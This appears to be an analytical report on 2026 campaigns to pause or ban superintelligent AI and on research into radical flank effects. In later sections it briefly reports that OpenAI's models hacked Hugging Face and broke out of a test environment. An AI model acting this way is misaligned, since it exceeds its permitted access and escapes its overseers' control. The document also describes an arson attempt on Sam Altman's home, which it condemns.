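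Amodei also asked for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. The six-week delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. The proposed legal wait would gain about two months.

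## 2026: Treaty campaigns, an act of violence and a split among pause campaigners

Campaigners asked governments to ban superintelligence outright, while employees of the frontier companies asked for tools to pace AI research. ControlAI took the campaigners' demand to lawmakers in several countries, and the Future of Life Institute made narrower requests. PauseAI and PauseAI US also both wanted a treaty, but by September they no longer agreed on how to talk about the people who build AI.

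### ControlAI's campaign for a ban

ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers, then ask them to support a public statement, and then to act in parliament. By March 2026, they had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026).

In June ControlAI launched a campaign in Canada with the support of 33 politicians from several parties. The *Campaign Statement* they support calls protecting Canadians from superintelligence a national security priority. It urges Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. One supporter, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois members of parliament. Samuel Buteau, a former AI safety researcher, leads the Canadian work, and ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 members of parliament and senators there in just over nine months. Someone who talks with Buteau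 regularly said he sticks to the risk of extinction and has tried to talk a politician out of mixing it with other issues. MIRI also prefers to keep extinction risk separate from other issues.

This request is close to MIRI's, since both call for an international prohibition that countries can verify. But the Canadian supporters did not endorse limits on chips, training runs or research, so a lawmaker could sign without accepting most of what MIRI's draft treaty would require. Canada also could not deliver the agreement alone. MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China joining, whereas ControlAI hopes that other countries will form a coalition and bring them in.

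ControlAI's supporters in Britain first asked for something like MIRI's off-switch. In March, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a group of members of parliament led by Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. It would have given the government last-resort powers over data centers and AI models.

By September Sobel wanted a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes legislation with the same aim in the United States. Later that month ControlAI's director, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must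 Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for another warning shot.

The letter to Burnham is better evidence of support for MIRI's aim than the 110 British endorsements ControlAI had collected by January, because the letter's signers asked for the prohibition itself. The government's refusal also shows that the support of 70 lawmakers is far short of a majority, and even further from securing a treaty.

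### The Future of Life Institute's September statements

In late September world leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The Future of Life Institute responded with two statements in five days.

In the first, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to adopt four measures immediately:

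- Companies would need a license both before developing a system and before releasing it, and would have to guarantee that it was safe and controllable.
- Companies would be liable for harm, and their executives would face criminal charges if it was significant.
- Development of the most dangerous abilities would stop, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
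- Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the country's market.

The second statement came from the institute's policy director. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) asked countries to press companies to limit the practice until researchers had made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware verification, so that the United States and China could one day make a deal and each check that the other was keeping it.

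Brakel's limits resemble a halt because they have no fixed end date, but they would restrict only one way of making AI more powerful. A company could still train a larger model by ordinary means, which MIRI would forbid. His second request is much the same as part of MIRI's off-switch.

Aguirre's measures differ from MIRI's mainly in who would act. A single country could adopt all four without waiting for a treaty. Even a country with no frontier developers would gain some leverage over companies by excluding them from its market. MIRI doubts that any national measure can prevent extinction while development continues elsewhere.

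Neither man defined recursive self-improvement. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, so a regulator would have to decide whether that counted. A broad definition would stop much of the work at the leading companies and come close to a halt in practice, while a narrow one might change very little.

### PauseAI's appeal for a broad movement

PauseAI's leaders think that campaigns like ControlAI's lack public pressure, which better arguments cannot supply. They say a lawmaker may leave a briefing convinced and still do nothing, because the industry is lobbying her and her voters never mention the subject. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes give an example from PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group but asked for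 more public support.

They list five things a pause would need:

1. a public mandate that politicians can see
2. agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is responsible
3. political will in several major powers
4. a technical and legal plan that is ready to use
5. an organization able to turn a sudden event into political action

PauseAI hopes to provide the first, third and fifth, and leaves the others mostly to experts and policy organizations, including MIRI and ControlAI. It holds protests mainly to show politicians how many people care. Its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

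The British government's refusal fits this account, since lawmakers' signatures alone did not persuade it. But ControlAI had won those signatures without a mass movement, and a critic pointed out that a government had already imposed one restriction on AI without public pressure. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without a constituency. But he argued that a ban imposed by one leader is easy for the next to undo, and that a lasting international pause goes against the interests of both industry and governments.

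PauseAI treats the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and says it would support a better one if it appeared. It campaigns for a pause because a movement needs one simple demand, and because a precise demand makes the movement harder for politicians to take over. In its published values, PauseAI welcomes people who worry about extinction, cybersecurity or democracy, provided they want the same thing. But da Rui and Fournes want the movement to stay focused on catastrophic risk and are wary of general hostility to AI. They say they will not ally with anyone they expect to foster violence.

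PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and its money was due to run out in October 2026. Fournes later reported a donation that would keep it going for about two more months. According to Goldman, the Future of Life Institute had become its largest single funder. Fournes said that people like Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. PauseAI therefore had strong reasons to care what moderates thought of it.

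### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police identified the suspect as 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama. He allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building.

The links Goldman found between the suspect and the campaign groups were through online forums that anyone could join. PauseAI said he had joined its Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had joined its public forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. Both groups said he had never been a member. They have an interest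 in minimizing the connection, but nothing in Goldman's report contradicts their accounts.

All three campaign groups rejected the attack. Stop AI said its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, thought peaceful organizing now mattered more because it gave people an alternative to violence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with Congress when the attack happened. She said her group prohibits violence and that the Discord server was separate from the channels the group uses for organizing.

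In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI condemned the attack as morally wrong and wrote that it opposes personal attacks on ethical grounds, whether or not they would help its cause. It acknowledged that some frightened people had lost faith in democracy and offered them hope that a pause was achievable.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, blamed their message as well as the attacker. She told Goldman that when people like Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She agreed that Elmore had never advocated violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing pause campaigners with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring public concerns could feed resentment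 and, at the margins, violence.

Weiss-Blatt's point has some merit, because a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that anything is justified. But any honest warning about a very large danger could have that effect, including warnings from the companies' own staff. The risk is more a reason for campaigners to offer frightened people lawful things to do than a reason to hide what they believe. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal was different because he wanted states to use force to enforce an agreement.

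### PauseAI disowns PauseAI US's leadership

Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI told its supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It said it was willing to point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also thought the AI safety community was starting to support a pause, and that vilifying people would make it harder for them to change their minds.

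The two groups had always been separate, but their shared name confused people. A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* had told PauseAI that a note explaining the difference would not work, because the public would credit or blame each group for what the other did. Someone interested in joining PauseAI's British chapter had hesitated because they assumed it endorsed Elmore's approach.

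The groups ask governments for much the same thing. At PauseAI US's spring 2026 conference in Washington, volunteers learned to ask congressional offices for a global treaty halting frontier AI development. They could also make a more moderate request, for support of a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to evaluate AI risks. Elmore gave a talk in favor of "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", but the lobbying workshop taught volunteers to be polite and professional. Someone from MIRI who attended in a personal capacity agreed with PauseAI US's platform more than online arguments had led them to expect.

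Elmore did not consider her manner a mistake. She has written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them, and that there is no right way to say so because the people concerned do not want to hear it. According to a skeptical reader's summary, she favors angry confrontation because she thinks the situation is an emergency, polite criticism is too easy to ignore, a confrontation can be the first step toward changing someone's mind, and public criticism brings in donations and volunteers. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she recalled that she had spent a decade as a leader in effective altruism before she lost a job and a community she loved because of her work for a pause.

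Yudkowsky sided with PauseAI on the separation. He denied that it was petty infighting and wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organization's name to do it. When a reader asked whether he agreed that criticizing someone's character conflicts with nonviolence, he replied that he was not endorsing every paragraph of the reasoning.

Many others who disliked Elmore's methods also rejected that part. They argued that people have to judge character when deciding whom to trust, and that criticism is not violence. One suggested that an organization should report what a company or its leaders did, such as withdrawing a safety promise, and let individuals judge the motives. This seems a better rule than PauseAI's, because it lets campaigners criticize harshly without requiring thousands of members to share one person's judgment. Another commenter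 suspected that PauseAI was really worried about money, and claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had by then stopped funding advocacy.

### Whether to condemn the people who build AI

Elmore's defenders argue that the public cannot both accept MIRI's view of the danger and keep admiring the people who create it. One thought a lasting shutdown would almost certainly require AI research to become taboo. Another doubted that polite requests sound sincere, because people who believe someone is about to kill them do not usually ask for a debate. A podcast host who had interviewed Elmore disagreed with some of her judgments but said seeing her go further made it easier for him to speak more bluntly.

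PauseAI US also expects to do good even if it never wins a treaty. It says most of its effect will probably come from moving the Overton window and making moderate safety measures more feasible. On this view, a group can be useful to people who find it unpleasant. A critic asked for evidence and thought that abrasive moral condemnation had not worked very well for animal advocates. In reply, the host could cite only his own experience.

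The people driven away are easier to identify. One commenter realized they had disliked PauseAI for perhaps more than a year because of the American group's actions. A man who works on AI safety said Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post he had meant as a joke. Another reader had also taken the post seriously and did not blame her for misunderstanding it. These are only a few complaints, and nobody has counted the volunteers who joined because they liked her bluntness.

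The argument was sharpest over her call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers, after some future disaster had turned the public against them. A defender replied that societies use courts instead of violence, and that reckless endangerment is already a crime. But to many people the name suggests executions and crimes invented after the fact. A critic pointed out that safety researchers could write papers for campaigners to show politicians, but would be much less likely to help a group that planned to put them on trial. Another argued that opponents fight hardest when they have no way to retreat.

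Voters and politicians can impose a halt without the companies' consent, and a campaign could lose every AI researcher's sympathy and still win an election. But so far people inside the companies have supplied some of the campaigners' best evidence. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, campaigners used Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk in a protest outside Downing Street. Fournes told AI safety workers to drop everything for a few days and contact politicians and journalists, saying the Overton window was unlikely to open any wider. He wanted Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, and Burnham to call a summit on one.

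Coxon criticized his former employers sharply, but he did not question his colleagues' sincerity, and Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, could publicly agree with him.

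## Does demanding a halt widen the debate or damage coalitions?

PauseAI US expects most of its influence to come from making moderate safety measures look reasonable, and MIRI set out to radically widen the Overton window. Critics such as MacAskill fear that demands for a halt put people off AI safety altogether. Sociologists have studied the same dispute in other movements as the "radical flank effect", the help or harm that a movement's most demanding groups do to its moderate ones.

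The sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study the effect systematically, in the American civil rights movement. According to Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, he found that white donors in the 1960s reacted to radical Black organizations by giving more money to moderate ones such as the NAACP. But researchers can rarely establish cause from history alone. A radical group may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already winning the public's attention, and it will then look as if the radicals caused the moderates' success.

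### Experiments on animal rights and climate groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first had either a moderate or a radical aim, and used either peaceful or extreme tactics. The second was moderate, and every participant read the same description of it. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. Activists using extreme tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

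Support for the moderate group was higher when the first group used extreme tactics, at 73.2 instead of 69.3 on a 100-point scale. In the other experiment, on animal rights, support was 5.25 instead of 5.01 on a shorter scale. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen participant who had read about extreme tactics would be more supportive than one who had not about 54 times in 100. Simpson and colleagues think the moderates looked less radical by comparison, which made them easier to identify with.

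A radical aim had no reliable effect on support for the moderates. Moderates paired with a group that pursued a radical aim peacefully, the combination most like MIRI's, scored 70.2 on climate and 5.12 on animal rights, compared with 68.4 and 4.90 when the other group was moderate in both aims and tactics. Chance could easily produce differences that small. The radical aim did greatly reduce support for the radicals themselves. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group paired with the moderates was 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animal products. Extreme tactics caused a smaller gap.

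Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favor a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. In ordinary life, people hear about groups weeks apart and may not distinguish between them. Opponents of a movement can also encourage the public to see radicals and moderates as one group, which could cancel or reverse the benefit.

The journal article *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect during a real campaign in Britain. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov polled a nationally representative sample for Social Change Lab just before the protests and again afterward, and 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental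 group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

The rise alone proves little, because a UN climate summit was in the news that same fortnight. But people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew the most also tended to warm the most to Friends of the Earth, which is better evidence. The link was weak, at about a tenth of a point more support for each extra point of awareness. Greater awareness did not go with more support for climate policies. People who were already cool toward environmental groups seemed to turn slightly against the policies, though this trend was too weak to be sure of. A moderate group can therefore gain supporters because of a radical flank without getting any closer to the law it wants.

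Other researchers have not found even that benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports an experiment on 8,001 French adults that compared a peaceful march with occupying an office building, blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. It found that extreme actions lowered support for the activists, for joining the movement and for policies such as a carbon tax, and that the more extreme the action, the larger the drop. A more moderate group gained nothing. The French sample was nearly three times as large as Simpson's two experiments combined.

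Two pairs of smaller experiments produced results between these. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants fictional news articles about protests with and without a radical flank. In Britain the flank raised support for the moderates, while in the United States it only lowered support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, who thought worse of disruptive activists but no worse of the climate movement.

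Most of these researchers wrote the protest descriptions themselves. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt's team instead used 100 real articles, drawn from all mainstream British coverage of disruptive environmental protests over two years. Their preliminary results were mixed but mainly positive for the public's environmental attitudes. Together, the studies make it likely that extreme tactics hurt the group that uses them, though moderates sometimes gain a little.

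### Whether MIRI is a radical flank

None of these experiments was about AI, and most tested tactics rather than demands. MIRI makes a radical demand but uses conventional tactics, such as publishing books, briefing officials and drafting treaties. Stop AI, which blocks doors, is closer to the groups in the studies. The research is therefore little reason for MIRI to expect its demand to help moderates by contrast, or for its critics to expect harm.

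*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property, so the wording of a demand may matter as well as its content. Yudkowsky's sentence about bombing data centers may have made MIRI look extreme in a way that a dry draft treaty does not, even though both proposals would let states use force. Holly Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg trial" would certainly count as inflammatory rhetoric.

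Whether a demand is radical also depends on who hears it. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicalism by how legitimate a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics seem to outside audiences. The American public does not seem to consider a halt radical. In a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for such a pause, and its choice of questions may have raised these figures. But if most voters already like the idea, a group that asks for it can't make milder groups seem more reasonable to them by contrast. Any flank effect would have to work on officials, company staff and AI researchers, whom none of these studies surveyed.

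The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 raised the possibility of a violent flank. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts members of the public who celebrated the attack with people in AI safety who condemned it. The suspect had posted in PauseAI's chat forum under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Details like that make it easy for opponents to present violent and peaceful critics of AI as one group, and Simpson and colleagues would expect moderates to suffer when that happens.

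### What people make of warnings about extinction

Researchers have tested messages about AI risk more directly, but they have mostly compared descriptions of the danger rather than demands for a halt. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal on Manifund, the director of Social Change Lab wrote that there was virtually no empirical research on getting people to act on AI governance.

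*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

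Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They name "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a message most people are likely to dismiss. But their test shows only that other messages were more compelling. Reading a message can make people more worried even if they find it less compelling than one about their children's safety.

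Social Change Lab got a similar result from a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that researchers measured participants' willingness to act after each had read about one of several harms from AI. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

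*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center. The comparison is uneven because signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest. The Statement on Superintelligence collected many more signatures than the Pennsylvania petition. The essay also cites a survey in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. That decline is doubtful, because Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation that ran the survey, describe concern as steady at around 60 percent.

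A message that does little for the public may still work on politicians. ControlAI won over more than a hundred British lawmakers by talking about extinction in private meetings, where it had time to explain the argument and answer questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found a similar effect at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. The 89 people who answered both surveys put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average beforehand and 56.9 percent afterward. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

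Soares measured the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to come, without a comparison group. Even so, the result fits ControlAI's experience that newcomers who hear the whole argument often find it persuasive. There were too few experts for their reaction to mean much, but expert reaction matters if officials consult experts before acting.

Some people who work on present-day harms, such as biased software, worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from their concerns. If so, halt campaigners would be hurting potential allies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe raised readers' ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern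 about immediate harms, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe. In one of the three experiments, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but a larger follow-up did not replicate this.

Moderate groups may not need the argument about extinction. In the summer of 2026, the research company Engagious asked conservative and liberal Americans to use a dial to record their moment-by-moment reactions to scripts about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six measures, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to go ahead, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

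In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent also wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. These voters may not have considered the chip tracking and data center inspections that MIRI's version would involve, but the poll suggests that politicians could back the off switch, MIRI's smaller request, at little political risk.

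### Whether the debate has widened

When Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in March 2023, he did not expect any government to adopt it. By the autumn of 2026, politicians in Britain, Canada and the United States were publicly calling for a ban on superintelligence, though no major government had accepted one.

Public opinion seems to have changed much less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on why countries might agree to a moratorium out of self-interest, cites a 2023 poll in which about 60 percent of respondents supported the six-month pause. This is close to the Future of Life Institute's figure for 2025, although the later question asked about a stricter pause. The public already supported a pause in 2023, and more politicians became willing to voice that support afterward.

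Campaigners deserve some credit for this, since ControlAI had won over its first hundred British lawmakers six months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. But that is ordinary persuasion, and showing a radical flank effect would require a case in which the demand for a halt helped another group win a more modest demand.

One such claim concerns the European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. An Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the letter had started a public conversation and made European policymakers more receptive to The Future Society, a more conventional policy group. This would be a positive flank effect, but it is one observer's impression, and the employee named no official who changed position and no clause of the Act that changed. ChatGPT, released four months before the letter,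 would have worried legislators anyway. The pause proposed in the letter was also a much smaller demand than MIRI's, so even a proven benefit would be weak evidence about the effects of demanding an indefinite halt.

The call for a ban may also have made a plan for pacing AI look sensible to Dean Ball. He opposed a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, then signed the milder July 2026 letter from company employees. But by then he had joined OpenAI, and its models had just broken out of a test environment. Either could explain why he signed, even if campaigners had no influence on him.

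The main rival explanation is that AI has become more capable. Anthropic and Amodei both attributed their new support for slowing down to what AI models can now do. They may not know or admit everything that influenced them, and a chief executive has reasons not to credit activists who protest against his company, but their explanation fits the timing well.

Engagious came close to testing this by accident. In July its script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August the details of the Hugging Face hack had come out, so the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the hack. Most participants had not heard of it. Many were horrified, and risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real.

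The researchers also changed other parts of the script and used focus groups, so it is unclear how much of the difference the hack made. The test does suggest that three years of warnings had left many conservatives unconvinced and that a single incident could sway them. Campaigners may matter more after an incident than before it, because frightened politicians need a proposal that is already written. That was Elmore's reason for organizing before any warning shot.

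### Whether anyone lost a bill, a grant or an ally

Critics of halt campaigns have described the damage mostly in general terms. Neither MacAskill nor the safety workers who declined to support PauseAI named a bill that failed because lawmakers associated it with a halt. As the campaigns grew, California and New York began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union began requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The campaigns did not prevent these laws, though they may have weakened or delayed them.

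Halt campaigners also attacked conditional pauses. The Open Philanthropy staff member wished that ControlAI had called responsible scaling policies insufficient instead of counterproductive, and feared that its attacks could discourage companies from adopting them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks anyway. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it blamed competition and unclear test results.

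The closest thing to a documented lost grant is MacAskill's story of the rich potential donor who dismissed AI safety as an attempt to stop AI. If MacAskill is right to blame the TIME essay, the essay may have cost other groups more money than MIRI has ever raised. But he was guessing at the cause, and nobody knows whether the person would otherwise have given anything. Spending by the largest funder grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so any harm to the field's total funding did not stop it from growing.

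PauseAI may have lost funding because of its association with PauseAI US. A commenter on the break between the two groups claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had refused to fund PauseAI under rules that excluded all advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence. The commenter said the second rule was broad enough to cover jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence, and blamed PauseAI US for much of large funders' anger at PauseAI. If this is accurate, a confrontational group cost a more conciliatory one its funding, which is a negative flank effect. The two groups make almost the same demand, though, so the harm would have come from PauseAI US's manner and the shared name. The reported rule against advocacy would also hurt groups that ask for much less than a halt. The commenter did not explain why SFF had adopted it.

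The clearest broken alliance is between those same two groups, and they also split over how to treat people at AI companies. The demand for a halt has not stopped others from cooperating. The Center for AI Safety, whose director argued for deterrence in early 2025, now works with campaigners for a global slowdown. Employees of the companies that MIRI wants to stop have signed statements alongside MIRI's president.

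This record probably understates the harm, because campaigners announce every lawmaker they win over, while aides who stop returning calls rarely say so publicly. Duleba expected some people to stop inviting MIRI to meetings, but no one could count how many invitations it lost. The evidence rules out damage severe enough to have stopped all moderate regulation, but not a steady loss of trust among officials and experts, which is what MIRI's more careful critics fear.

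### Why people can agree on the effects and still disagree

Even if researchers settled all of this and everyone accepted the answer, people could still reasonably disagree about whether the campaign was worthwhile. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Ruth and Omar agree that a campaign raises the chance of a worldwide halt by 1 percentage point and lowers the chance that governments adopt conditional rules by 10 points. Conditional rules would stop developers only if their systems failed certain tests. Ruth and Omar disagree about how likely extinction is with a halt, with conditional rules, and with neither.

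| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with neither | 95% | 20% |
| Risk with conditional rules | 90% | 10% |
| Risk with a halt | 30% | 5% |
| Reduction in risk from the better chance of a halt | 0.65 points | 0.15 points |
| Increase in risk from the worse chance of rules | 0.50 points | 1.00 point |
| Overall effect of the campaign | Risk falls by 0.15 points | Risk rises by 0.85 points |
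| Break-even ratio | 13 | 1.5 |

For Ruth, a halt removes 65 points of risk and rules remove 5. A campaign that makes a halt 1 percentage point more likely and rules 10 percentage points less likely therefore removes 0.65 points of risk and adds 0.50. For Omar, a halt removes 15 points and rules remove 10, so the same campaign removes 0.15 points and adds 1.00.

The break-even ratio is the number of points of risk that a halt removes divided by the number that rules remove. It gives the largest drop in the chance of rules that a person should accept for each point added to the chance of a halt. That limit is 13 points for Ruth and 1.5 for Omar. The campaign lowers the chance of rules by 10 points for each point it adds to the chance of a halt, so Ruth should support it and Omar should oppose it.

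Ruth and Omar disagree because they differ on how much good conditional rules would do compared with a halt, not because Ruth is far more pessimistic. If she thought that rules would cut the risk from 95 to 60 percent, her ratio would fall to about 1.9 and she would oppose the campaign too. If Omar thought that rules would cut it only from 20 to 19 percent, his ratio would rise to 15 and he would support the campaign. MIRI thinks rules would do very little because it expects a dangerous system to pass the tests. Christiano thought that very good rules might cut the risk tenfold.

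The direction of the flank effect also matters. If demanding a halt makes conditional rules more likely, as PauseAI US hopes, then the campaign reduces risk on both sets of figures, and Ruth and Omar have no reason to disagree about it. Evidence that the campaign makes those rules less likely would matter much more to Omar than to Ruth. He should turn against it if it lowers the chance of rules by more than 1.5 points for each point it adds to the chance of a halt.

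The illustration also treats rules and a halt as separate outcomes, but one may affect the other. Hubinger expected that a full stop, if it came at all, would come through conditional rules. If a 10-point drop in the chance of rules also lowered the chance of a later halt by 1 point, the campaign would gain nothing and Ruth should oppose it as well. MIRI instead worries that weak rules would lead governments to think they had done enough. In that case, losing the rules would make a halt more likely, and the campaign would look better to both of them.
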